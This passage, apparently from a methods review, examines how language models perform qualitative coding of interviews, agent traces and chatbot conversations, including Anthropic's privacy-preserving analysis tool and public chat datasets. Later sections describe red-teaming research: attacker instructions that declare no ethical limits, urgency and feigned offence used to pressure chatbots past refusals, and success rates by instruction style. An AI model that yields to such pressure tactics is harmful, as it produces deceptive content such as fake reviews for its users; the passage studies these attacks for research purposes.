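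That contrast comes from a single study, *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari, 2025), which used 30 Japanese interviews about "sacred moments", experiences of strong connection between patients and the people treating them. One researcher analysed the interviews. ChatGPT analysed the same transcripts three times with a general prompt and twice more following other methods. The article calls the model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others.

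The percentages do not measure whether ChatGPT and the human analyst agreed on each interview, because the analyst had not recorded which interviews contained which theme. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that they could not calculate kappa. Their tables give only the number of interviews in which ChatGPT found each theme, and the agreement rates seem to be based on those counts. ChatGPT found "building relationships" in at least 25 of the 30 interviews every time, and the article reports high agreement. It found "no experience of sacred moments" in one or two, and the article reports low agreement, although ChatGPT's count would be correct if only one or two people had no such experience to describe.

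The researcher found that some people attributed events to fate, but ChatGPT missed this theme in every interview, under every method. This is a gap in coverage, but not clearly a cultural one, because the article's example, "some things are determined by fate", states the theme explicitly. The researcher had also conducted the interviews in person, whereas ChatGPT received the transcripts without any background.

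The 30% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well models handle cultural nuance. The 80% figure has more support. Kon and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched 83% of a human analysis of interviews at eye clinics. In another reviewed study, Prescott and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard matched 71% of human themes inductively and 50–58% deductively.

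The review also found similar problems with quotation and depth. Four of five studies that had models pick out quotations reported some that were invented, paraphrased or attributed to the wrong person. In three of the four studies that looked at building themes, the models' themes were more descriptive than people's. Wachinger and colleagues, in *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections*, were surprised by how closely ChatGPT's themes resembled an experienced researcher's, but most of ChatGPT's themes were descriptive. Vikan and colleagues had a small model, Mistral-7B, attempt reflexive analysis. It missed irony and invented quotations, and checking its output added to the researchers' work.

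Few of these studies were designed to look for new themes, but some found them. Chubb and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyze interviews from a New Zealand drug rehabilitation service. Its themes sometimes differed from the researchers' own, and comparing the two led to a richer interpretation. In Jeminiwa and colleagues' study of young adults with asthma, the models also produced themes that the human analysis lacked, but they misread some nuances. A theme that nobody else found may be an insight or an error, so someone has to check it against the data.

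All of these results come from older models. Gierbolini-Rivera counted 59 uses of a model, 37 of which were ChatGPT, in versions including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Companies have since replaced every model in the review. Salgado and colleagues cite work in which newer versions agreed better with human coders, so the coverage figures are probably too low for today's models. But better agreement does not necessarily mean deeper analysis, particularly if the human themes in the answer key are mostly topic summaries.

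### AutoTraceGT and the failures of agents

For records of AI agents, the most direct comparison with human analysts uses somewhat newer models. AutoTraceGT, which Lu and colleagues presented in August 2026, automates grounded theory. It works in rounds:

1. In open coding, a model reads one trajectory in stretches of about 50 messages, carrying notes from one stretch to the next. It writes codes of two to five words for what the agent does, and attaches a short quotation to each.
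2. In axial coding, a second model takes the codes from a batch of 30 trajectories, groups them into categories and records how the categories are related.
3. A codebook manager compares the new categories with those from earlier rounds. It adds a category, merges it into an existing one, splits one or flags a problem.
4. The program draws another batch and repeats these steps until it reaches saturation, which here means two rounds in a row in which fewer than 20% of the manager's actions added a category.
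5. In theoretical coding, another model picks one core category and writes an account of how the others relate to it.

For instance, the manager started a category called "edit application errors" with nine examples from coding-agent trajectories. Later rounds produced ten near-duplicates, including "misapplied edits" and "syntax-breaking edits". The manager merged them all into the original category, which had 84 examples by the tenth version.

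The stopping rule is clear and anyone can check it, but it measures the manager's behavior rather than whether there is more meaning to find in the data. The manager's instructions are to merge whenever possible, which makes new categories rarer. When Lu and colleagues changed the instructions to treat adding and merging evenly, the program still met the rule, but with 26 categories instead of 20. Braun and Clarke's suspicion that coarse codes make saturation easy to reach applies here too. The data can also run out before the program meets the rule. With batches of 30, a collection of 50 trajectories lasts only two rounds, and the first starts from an empty codebook, so the program could hardly meet the rule without smaller batches.

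Lu and colleagues tested coverage on 200 failed trajectories for which human experts had already written a list of failure types and an explanation of each failure. GPT-5-mini did the coding, and GPT-5 decided whether AutoTraceGT's categories matched the experts' list and explanations.

| Collection | Experts' failure types recovered | Recovered in a single pass | Individual explanations covered |
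|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

When the same model coded as many trajectories as would fit in its context window and wrote the codebook in a single pass, it did worse on all three collections (single-pass column). This gives some support to De Paoli's advice to divide up the work, though the model may also have seen fewer trajectories in the single pass. On GAIA, AutoTraceGT recovered nearly three quarters of the failure types, but its categories covered the experts' explanations for only 58% of the failures (last column), so a team using it to learn why its agents failed would miss a good deal.

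Because GPT-5 scored the overlap, Lu and colleagues had two graduate students judge 100 pairs of categories without seeing its ratings. Kappa was 0.74 between the two students, and 0.66 and 0.76 between each student and GPT-5. When both students disagreed with GPT-5, they usually saw a match that it had rejected, so it probably rejected slightly too many. The percentages are still approximate, because none of AutoTraceGT's own recovery rates corresponds to a whole number of the failure types listed for its collection (75% of ALFWorld's 15 would be 11.25), and it is unclear how the researchers counted.

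AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories that matched nothing on the experts' lists. The students reviewed them with excerpts from the trajectories and judged all 17 to be real behaviours. Both classed 14 of them as related to failure. In one category, a shopping agent kept switching between turning pages and starting over, without using anything it had read. The experts' list had only a general label for inefficient plans.

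This is the best evidence of novelty in any of these comparisons, because people checked the new categories against the data. But the students were asked whether each category was valid, not whether it mattered, and some of the novelty comes from splitting categories more finely. The experts might have seen the page-switching and decided that "inefficient plan" was enough. A harder test would be to ask a developer which of the 17 categories would change how they fixed the agent.

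The theoretical coding also shows signs of going deeper than a topic summary. For agents that browse the web, it suggested that success depends less on clicking a visible button than on checking the result before declaring the task finished. In a statistical model, clicking was associated with success, but clicking and then finishing without a check was associated with failure. A developer could act on this claim, and other researchers could dispute it. The statistical result isn't independent confirmation, because the program had access to which runs had failed when it built the categories, and a language model also did the labelling for the statistical check.

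The experts who wrote the failure lists had described early errors cascading through later steps, while AutoTraceGT described agents that stop responding to feedback and repeat themselves. These descriptions are compatible, but neither covers the other. A complete codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91 on the three larger collections for which Lu and colleagues recorded costs, so a team that already has human analysts could afford one as a second opinion.

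### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Average agreement between a model and human coders can hide coding errors that vary with who is speaking. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao warn of such errors in *Using large language models for qualitative analysis can introduce serious bias*. A model that makes more errors on one group's words can make groups appear to differ when they don't. A scanner that misses more refusals on hard tasks can create a similar false difference between hard and easy tasks.

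A model that codes most conversations correctly can still create a false difference between groups of users. Suppose native and non-native speakers of English object to a chatbot's refusals equally often, in 20% of conversations. A model recognises 90% of the native speakers' objections but only 60% of the non-native speakers', perhaps because the latter object more politely or in less familiar words. It raises no false alarms. The team would then report objections in 18% of native speakers' conversations and 12% of non-native speakers', and might conclude that non-native speakers mind refusals less. If the two groups have equal numbers of conversations, the model has still coded 95% of them correctly, so a team that checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

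A reflexive analyst can make the same mistake. The complaints handler, for example, might well be quicker to notice anger in a familiar accent. But one analyst's bias affects one study, whereas thousands of teams may use the same model, and its bias would then affect all their results.

Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, show rank through levels of politeness and express themselves indirectly, all of which could mislead a model trained mostly on English. Their study did not compare the same interviews in two languages, so its results don't isolate that effect.

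Researchers have rarely studied whether bias affects how language models code data. Of the 42 health studies Gierbolini-Rivera reviewed, only one examined a model's bias systematically, and it did not concern coding. In that study, Chandler and colleagues asked ChatGPT about HIV prevention and found that it gave more detailed and tailored answers when they described the user as Black.

The remedy is for people to label conversations from each group that the team wants to compare, and for the team to calculate the model's error rates separately for each group. In the invented logs, 100 genuine objections from each group would be enough to reveal a gap between 90% and 60%. Finding them would mean reading about 500 conversations per group, because only one conversation in five contains an objection. The team also has to know which group each speaker belongs to, which deployment logs often don't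 record.

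## Analysing conversations that no researcher may read

Someone has to read some of the conversations to find out how often a model miscodes them. The three outside groups that studied Claude conversations in spring 2026 could not read any, because Anthropic showed them only aggregated results. This kind of coding is very different from reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers read the data closely and interpret it themselves.

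### How Anthropic Insights works

The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*, under the name it had then. Suppose a real user had the bakery conversation with Claude, and a researcher wants to know how Claude responds when users object to a refusal. The tool works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers the researcher's questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Some questions have fixed options or a scale, and the tool simply counts the answers. Others are open-ended, and the model answers in a sentence or two without names or other identifying details. For the bakery conversation, it might write: "The assistant apologised and offered a template for the review."
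2. Software converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in 2024) that places answers with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into k clusters, with k chosen in advance. It starts with k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
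4. Another model names the clusters. In 2024 it read 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.
5. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

The model that names a cluster reads only these short answers, not the conversations themselves. A two-sentence answer about the bakery conversation would probably leave out the user's complaint about the word "liar". The cluster might then be named "Apologise and offer partial help after an objection". That name would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the template was a goodwill gesture or the same review with one word missing.

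The tool has an advantage over clustering the conversations themselves, which tends to group them by subject. This researcher asked about Claude's response, so the fake review, the late essay and the doctor's note could all end up in one cluster. But the complaints handler had to read the transcripts to learn that it mattered whether the user treated the refusal as an insult, and a researcher who hasn't thought of that won't ask the tool about it.

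### What the 2024 validation covered

Tamkin and colleagues tested each stage of the tool, and some of these tests did involve people reading conversations:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People checked the model's summaries | 200 conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate |
| People checked which cluster each conversation went to | 5,904 assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |
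| People and Claude rated how concerning each conversation was | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
| The tool sorted invented conversations into known subjects | 19,476 ordinary and 19,488 harmful conversations | 94% and 84% correct |

These are good results for finding out what people talk to Claude about. The last test was probably easier than real use, because Claude had written each conversation to fit a particular subject. The mistakes in the first test mostly came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

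Almost all of this concerns what the conversations are about, which in Braun and Clarke's terms would give topic summaries. The ratings of concern are an exception, but a high rank correlation only shows that Claude and the human raters put conversations in a similar order. They could still disagree about how many were harmful.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to use the published accuracy figures to support clusters about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because the 2024 paper did not validate such questions. Yet one of the outside groups, at the University of Oxford, wanted to study exactly these topics. Its early results include links between Claude refusing or disagreeing and people pushing back, and between Claude being warm and people being more positive.

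The same tool produced both measures in those comparisons. If a user writes "thank you so much!", a model may infer both that the user is happy and that Claude was warm. The two measures would then be correlated even if Claude's warmth had no effect on the user's mood. One test would be to have the model judge Claude's warmth from Claude's messages alone and the user's mood from the user's messages alone.

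### The pilot with three outside groups

The other two groups were METR, the evaluation organisation, and a laboratory at Stanford. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude's chat website, and METR studied conversations from Claude Code. Anthropic could review the groups' work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that could aid misuse, but otherwise had no say in their conclusions (Anthropic, 2026).

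Researchers at Anthropic spend weeks revising their questions, but the outside groups couldn't do this because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. Anthropic then ran the final questions on Claude conversations, checked every cluster by hand and sent the groups the results.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford team drafted its questions from earlier research and its own ideas. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand, and at first the model agreed with their labels 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until the model matched every label, but they tested it on the same conversations they had used to find the faults. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be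 compatible with a true accuracy of only 74%.

Next they ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the options. This measure can reveal a question that gets the same answer every time. It also led the team to change three scales from five points to six, so that the model could no longer default to the midpoint. It can't show that the answers are right, because a model that answered at random would also produce an even spread.

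The team found friction, its term for anything that slowed the user down, in about half of the Claude conversations. One cluster of responses to friction was named "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals". According to its description, users had tried urgency, emotional stakes and social pressure. Shao and colleagues coded such descriptions by hand and classed this one as an active response, in which the user moves the conversation forward.

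People here interpreted a description that one model had written from another model's answers. The security tester would recognise the tactics, but the complaints handler might ask how many of these users had a good reason to object, since "pressure to bypass" already implies that Claude was right to refuse. Neither could answer that question from the results. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the Claude conversations or analyse individual conversations qualitatively.

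Claims based on labels can also become stronger as people repeat them. Anthropic reports that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The Stanford paper's figure is 56% of the conversations that contained a task whose stakes the model could assess. Since 34% of all conversations had no such task, the share of all conversations is about 37%. The instructions gave "client email requiring careful wording" as an example of a consequential task. A reader who could open twenty of these conversations would soon know whether most involved contracts or emails.

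Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it "strongly suspected" that the wording had led to misleading descriptions. It couldn't confirm this because its own staff don't read the conversations either when they use the tool for research. They presumably noticed something wrong in the descriptions, so a badly worded question that produced plausible descriptions could have gone undetected.

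Researchers can check some of a model's answers without reading the conversations. METR asked Claude how long tasks would have taken without AI, and Claude's estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records of each session. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in those records. These checks are useful when a second record exists, but automatic records don't show whether an apology was a concession.

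### What Anthropic's warnings mean for a reflexive analyst

Anthropic warns the outside groups about ways the results can mislead them. A reflexive analyst would normally deal with each of these problems by reading the conversations.

A model will answer a question even when the conversation gives it nothing to go on. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking for each user's attitude to running. The model might infer that a user who asked for book recommendations prefers to sit still, and report that they dislike running. Similarly, if asked what Claude did wrong, the model will find some fault, however trivial, in every conversation. The resulting clusters will greatly overstate how often things go wrong.

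Anthropic sensibly recommends offering a "nothing notable" option, or first filtering out conversations to which the question doesn't apply. The Stanford question about stakes had such an option. Familiarisation would prevent more of these mistakes, though. Anyone who had read thirty conversations would know that users seldom mention running, and would probably drop the question. They might also notice something worth asking about instead.

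The descriptions also tend to overstate harm. In the instructions for naming broader clusters, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", which makes sense for finding abuse, another of the tool's uses. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to describe possible harms. It may therefore label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

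The conversation about the landlord's deposit could easily end up under the first of these labels. A reflexive analyst might be just as critical of it, with a code such as "warning as formality", but could reread the disclaimer and the letter, decide whether the code was fair, and change it. With Anthropic Insights, the researcher can soften a label's wording but can't find out how many of the conversations the original label fairly described.

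Tamkin and colleagues published the tool's instructions, so a researcher can tell readers about its preference for naming harm. Most users of a commercial model can't describe its slant this well. Disclosure is only part of reflexivity, though. The analyst should also examine how the influence affected particular readings, which requires access to the conversations. Claude is also judging its own conversations, and the researcher can't learn what effect this has from the instructions or by comparing Claude's judgement of a conversation with their own.

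Cluster sizes are also unreliable. A behaviour that the model describes in two ways may end up in two clusters, while several small topics may be grouped into one. Each conversation can belong to only one cluster per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its website cover several topics. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using questions with fixed options for counts.

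The complaints handler and the security tester can each give reasons when they disagree about a theme, but a difference between two runs of the tool may come from chance, with no reason behind it to discuss. A researcher could still learn something by running the tool ten times and looking for clusters that recur. The cost would be modest, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated about $49 for 100,000 conversations in 2024, but the obstacle is the review before each release.

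That obstacle affects the whole analysis. The outside groups could rearrange the clusters they received, but they couldn't revise a question after seeing the results it gave on Claude conversations, the way the complaints handler revised the code "apologises". They would also have missed any pattern too rare to meet the minimum cluster size, however important.

### The privacy reason

There is a strong case for not letting researchers read the conversations, because people tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and failing marriages, and using a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to share these with researchers. Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check a sample of 5,000 conversations for private information. About 10% contained details that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

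Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results before publishing them. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that layered protections of this kind are insufficient without formal privacy guarantees, and that the audit assumed too limited an attacker.

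Stronger privacy protection is likely to leave researchers less to interpret. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Both changes are reasonable responses to the audit, but the complaints handler took the name of a theme from a distinctive phrase, "I didn't mean to suggest". The tool's 2024 instructions also required the model to leave out all proper nouns. If the model had followed that instruction on Eileen Joy's child protection documents, it would have removed the word "Māori", the subject of the code "Māori as hard to reach".

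The details that let readers judge an interpretation are often the ones that could identify someone. Better models may write more perceptive summaries, but a summary that kept everything an analyst needs would still often reveal too much.

Privacy is a good reason to keep outsiders from reading people's conversations without permission, but it doesn't make the results more accurate or rule out all reading. A small number of Anthropic employees may already read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's rules. Researchers can also look for conversations whose users have agreed to share them.

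### Public datasets

WildChat is the obvious place to start. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. An analyst can read the conversations in full, return to them, quote them and let others check the quotations, which is enough for all six phases of reflexive thematic analysis. Researchers can also combine reading with machine coding. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) used 11,429 WildChat conversations containing Python code and divided the stages of analysis between a model and the researchers.

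However, the analyst will know very little about who is speaking. WildChat records a scrambled internet address and a rough location, but not age, occupation or purpose. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users are probably more technically literate than most, because the chatbots were on a website for machine learning developers. It still calls WildChat probably the best public dataset. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations in the later data and used only conversations from before September 2024, so the models they studied are now old.

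Other collections have different gaps. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a site for trying out models, has no dates or user identifiers, according to *RAW* (2026). An analyst therefore can't tell whether ten similar conversations came from ten people or one. ShareChat gathers conversations that users made public themselves. Of the 129,584 conversations in the version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined, only 911 were with Claude. People presumably share conversations they find funny, impressive or outrageous, so an analyst could learn a lot from it about what people think is worth showing others, but less about routine use at work.

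### Donated conversations and interviews

Donated logs, such as the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, come closer to ordinary use. The analyst can also ask donors what they meant. For the deposit conversation, the donor could explain whether "you're basically my lawyer" was a joke.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs conversations with the users' own thoughts about them, and records the users' age, education, occupation and reasons for using AI. An analyst could compare what someone typed after a refusal with what they were thinking. But people who know that researchers will see their thoughts may behave differently, and are unlikely to ask for a fake doctor's note. Users who donate their conversations also can't give permission on behalf of other people they describe, such as a landlord or sister.

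Interviews can reach people who would never hand over their chats. They show how people understand and remember a refusal, but not exactly what the chatbot wrote. Anthropic has interviewed its own employees and studied their use of Claude Code alongside their answers. The employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work. *Generative Confidants* combined interviews with shared chats, so a reflexive analyst could compare a participant's account of a conversation with the conversation itself. This combination is probably the best material for reflexive work, but the study had only 24 participants.

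Conducting far more interviews brings back the original problem. An AI interviewer run by Anthropic questioned 80,508 people about their hopes and fears for AI, and nobody could read that many interviews closely. In a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, one participant described the findings as "about what you'd expect". An analyst who selected a hundred of the interviews and read them closely might find something more surprising.

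### Readers inside the company

The remaining option is for an employee with suitable permission to read Claude conversations and do a full reflexive analysis of current use, which no outsider can do at present. They would have to disclose that they work for the company whose product they are judging. They probably couldn't publish extracts, so readers would have to trust their interpretation without seeing the evidence for it.

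A smaller check would avoid most of these difficulties. An employee could answer an outside group's questions about 300 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing the model's answers, and report only how often their answers differed from the model's. At five minutes per conversation, this would take about 25 hours. The result would have given Oxford some idea of how well the model judges emotions, and might have shown whether the removed question was at fault. Anthropic's staff did something similar in 2024, when they read 200 conversations to validate the tool.

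Anthropic could also ask users whether approved researchers may read their conversations. The Claude Code users in METR's sample had already agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. This suggests that some users would say yes, although their existing agreement doesn't permit researchers to read the data. The complaints handler could then read several hundred of the volunteers' conversations, develop themes and turn one theme into a question with fixed options.

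Volunteers would differ from other users, and most people with something to hide would decline. But Anthropic Insights could be used to ask the handler's question about both the volunteers' conversations and everyone else's, and to compare the answers. If Claude made amends in 0.8% of the volunteers' conversations and 3% of the others, the handler would know that the volunteers' conversations were a poor guide to the rest. Similar figures would be reassuring about that one pattern, but not about patterns that never occur in the volunteers' conversations.

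## What there is to interpret in model outputs and red-team transcripts

If enough users agreed, the complaints handler could read several hundred real conversations in full, though a chatbot would have written much of the text. Reflexive thematic analysis grew out of research on interviews and other accounts that people give of their lives, and its analysts look for what speakers mean and take for granted. They may not be able to read a chatbot's "I'm so sorry" in this way, because there may be nobody who feels sorry.

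The handler can still interpret the apology, but the evidence an interpretation needs depends on what it is about.

### Four objects of interpretation

| Object | Example | Evidence that could support a reading |
|---|---|---|
| The user's meaning | Was "you're basically my lawyer" a joke? | The rest of the conversation, and ideally the user's own explanation |
| The attacker's aims | Why did the tester invent a sister who may have to close the bakery? | The transcript, the tester's instructions and the tester's own explanation |
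| The reply as a cultural product | What idea of good service makes an apology the right response to an offended customer? | A close reading of many replies |
| The chatbot's disposition | Does taking offence make the chatbot more likely to give way? | An experiment that changes only the offence |

Users and attackers are people, so reflexive thematic analysis suits questions about them much as it suits interviews. But an attacker is playing a role. The tester who took offence at the word "liar" probably wasn't hurt, and an analyst who coded the message as distress would have treated acted offence as real.

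The method also suits replies read as cultural products, texts that carry the habits and assumptions of the people and companies behind them. Reflexive analysis doesn't require a single speaker with an experience to report. Clarke, for example, studied talk shows. A chatbot's replies draw on an enormous amount of human writing and on its developer's decisions about tone. An analyst can ask why the chatbot apologises unnecessarily for a refusal, and what view of customers this implies, without deciding whether the chatbot meant anything by it.

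A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a claim that a chatbot has one needs a causal test. "Making amends for a refusal" began as an interpretation, but a developer who reads it will probably conclude that taking offence makes the chatbot give way. The forty transcripts suggest this but can't establish it, because the testers who took offence may also have asked for smaller favours or written longer messages.

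The handler could test the claim by cutting off each of the forty conversations just before the tester's objection and writing two versions of that objection, one offended and one that only repeats the request. Running each version of each conversation 25 times would give 2,000 replies. An interviewer can't ask the same person a question 25 times and get a first reaction each time. If the chatbot complied much more often after the offended version, that would be good evidence for the causal claim. Whether the help was a way of making amends would still be a matter of interpretation.

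*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) is closer to this kind of test than to a reflexive reading. The researchers had invented users talk with the companion chatbot Replika and counted its harmful replies for each type of user and scenario. When one user described drinking every night to manage flashbacks, Replika replied, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." The scenarios written for a user with an anxiety disorder produced no harmful replies, but they also differed from the other scenarios, so it's unclear whether the disorder or the scenarios made the difference.

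### Thirteen dimensions of red-teaming instructions

Feffer and colleagues studied the instructions given to attackers in 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their study is the closest thing to a reflexive thematic analysis of red-teaming. The instructions suit this kind of analysis well because people wrote many of them and had reasons for what they included.

Three of the researchers independently reviewed overlapping subsets, wrote detailed codes and merged them over several rounds. They treated coder disagreement as "material for discussion rather than measurement error", as Braun and Clarke recommend. When definitions of harm kept overlapping with worked examples, two of the researchers recoded the instructions to separate the definitions from the examples.

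They also gave a commercial AI research agent a spreadsheet of the works and asked it to compare the types of instruction, which they describe as supplementary brainstorming. The agent's output inspired an early version of their table, which they then revised and checked against the original sources. They disclose that the tool "may have implicitly shaped" which dimensions they found, a reflexive statement specific enough for readers to use. Checking the table against the sources shows that each dimension is accurate, but not that the researchers would have chosen the same ones without the agent.

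The analysis produced thirteen dimensions, including instruction length, participants' expertise, time limits and other resources, and incentives. Each has a range, such as a single line to several hundred words for length. Someone could have listed most of these dimensions before reading any instructions, so in Braun and Clarke's terms they are topic categories rather than themes. They suited the researchers' purpose, because an experiment needs properties that can vary. Codebook thematic analysis would have been a more accurate name for the method.

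Feffer and colleagues noticed a contrast that could have become a theme. Instructions for programs typically assign a role and often state that no ethical limits apply, while instructions for people usually open with an objective and frequently list things they must not do. A reflexive analyst might have called this "limits for people, licence for programs" and asked what it implies about who the organisers think can do harm. Other researchers could have disputed that interpretation, but they probably wouldn't dispute that instructions vary in length.

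### How instructions shape what red-teaming finds

The researchers then tested whether instructions affect results. They took five real sets of instructions written for people and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. One attacking model followed each version against five target models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether each attack succeeded.

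Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm and 16.1% of the time when they were moderately specific. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. The success rate was 21.7% with worked examples and 14.4% without them. Instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't. The same patterns appeared when the experiment was repeated with a leading commercial model, first as the target and then as the attacker.

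The evidence about wording alone is weaker. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but both change what the attacker is looking for. For example, an instruction about "physical harm" and one about making ricin, a poison, are different requests. Examples and definitions are closer to pure differences in wording, but they were fixed features of the original instructions. With only five originals, their apparent effects could come from something else in the same text, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge.

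Either way, the experiment supports the claim that the organisers of red-teaming help create the data they collect. With the same attacking model and settings, changing the instructions changed which attacks were produced and how many succeeded. Braun and Clarke argue that an analyst's reading helps create the meaning of a text, but here the organisers had already shaped the texts before any analyst read them.

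Suppose the company that commissioned the forty transcripts had told its testers, "If it refuses, act hurt." That instruction would explain why so many testers took offence. The chatbot did write most of a fake review, so the theme could still be sound, but the handler might never have found it without that instruction. If the company had suggested flattery instead, the same testers might have produced forty transcripts with no insults. Anyone who analyses red-team transcripts should therefore read the instructions and publish or at least describe them. People may follow instructions less literally than the attacking model did, so the size of the effect in human exercises is unknown.

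### Reflexive studies of chats with chatbots

Researchers who study companion and mental-health chatbots often use reflexive thematic analysis, mostly to learn about the users. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* uses weekly interviews and chats that participants annotated to explore how people formed relationships with the chatbots. The researchers did not seek agreement between coders and stayed close to what participants explicitly described. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) combines interviews and notes with participants' chats with a chatbot called Zenny. One of its three themes is that chatbot support was convenient but less welcome than support from people.

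Themes may be about the human side even when the data are transcripts of the interactions. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a researcher with expertise in disability analysed such transcripts using Braun and Clarke's six phases, and the final themes reflected "participants' perspectives on their interactions". Volpato and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted the chatbots' language, and could read the warm replies alongside the users' own accounts of trusting them.

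Other studies keep the method's name but change its procedure. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) describes mental-health chatbots that imitate their own users. Its lead author coded chat logs and survey comments using the study's existing measures of believability and engagement, and stopped at saturation. Braun and Clarke would accept the deductive coding but not the use of saturation to decide when to stop.

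The label fits *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) even less well. The researchers collected over 5.7 million descriptions that users had written to create characters on Character.AI and analysed 2,468 of them. They called their method "reflective thematic analysis" but used a shared codebook and reported a kappa of 0.82. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted basic facts such as a character's age and gender, and people checked its answers for 149 characters. Among the most popular characters, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, and 26% had descriptions with a power imbalance.

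These figures are based on descriptions of how creators want characters to behave, and Kieserman and colleagues make no claim about how the characters actually behave. A chatbot may be polite even if its creator described the character as dangerous and possessive.

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026) is the study most clearly about model output. It examined 432 answers to requests for financial advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The prompts gave a financial adviser and a client one of 16 combinations of religious identity, including none, and asked about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The researchers read all the answers, used ChatGPT to help generate codes, then reviewed the codes and made the final decisions.

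Their most developed theme is that the chatbots presented financial choices as moral or religious duties. For example, ChatGPT described planning ahead as "part of fulfilling our duty to family and community" when both adviser and client were Muslim. Someone reading this reply as a cultural product would notice that "our" turns a sales conversation into one between members of the same faith, but a search for religious terms would miss this.

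The other themes are much less developed. "Technical framing", "communication style" and "cultural signaling" are each a single code with a new name and the same count, and the fifth theme, "neutral", covers three answers with nothing to report. The counts for communication style also look wrong. By those counts, a polite or formal tone appeared in 134 of Grok's 144 answers and in only one of Gemini's. A gap that wide is more likely due to the coding than to a difference between the chatbots, and an analyst who had coded the answers by hand would probably have noticed it.

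The controlled prompts do more to support the study's claims about behaviour. When neither adviser nor client had a stated religion, the answers almost never contained religious content, so the identities in the prompt must have caused most of it. The explanations for the behaviour remain speculative. Khan and colleagues suggest, for example, that the chatbots used Islamic financial terms more fluently than Hindu ones because their training data contained more about Islamic finance. They may well be right, but they did not test this.

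Studies not presented as reflexive can be just as useful. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), two researchers read 150 conversations in which chatbots tried to influence people who had posted toxic comments, and built a shared codebook of six themes. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), GPT-4o identified the main topics in chat histories that users had donated, but it would take closer reading to learn what those conversations with their companions meant to them.

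### What interviews with red-teamers add

A transcript shows what an attacker typed, but the reason is often unclear. The security tester coded the bakery story as "pressure through an invented injury", but the attacker may have been bored or copying a trick that had worked the day before.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, in December 2022 and January 2023. They asked participants to demonstrate an attack during the interview. Curiosity and fun were major motives, along with some concern about the harm models could do. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

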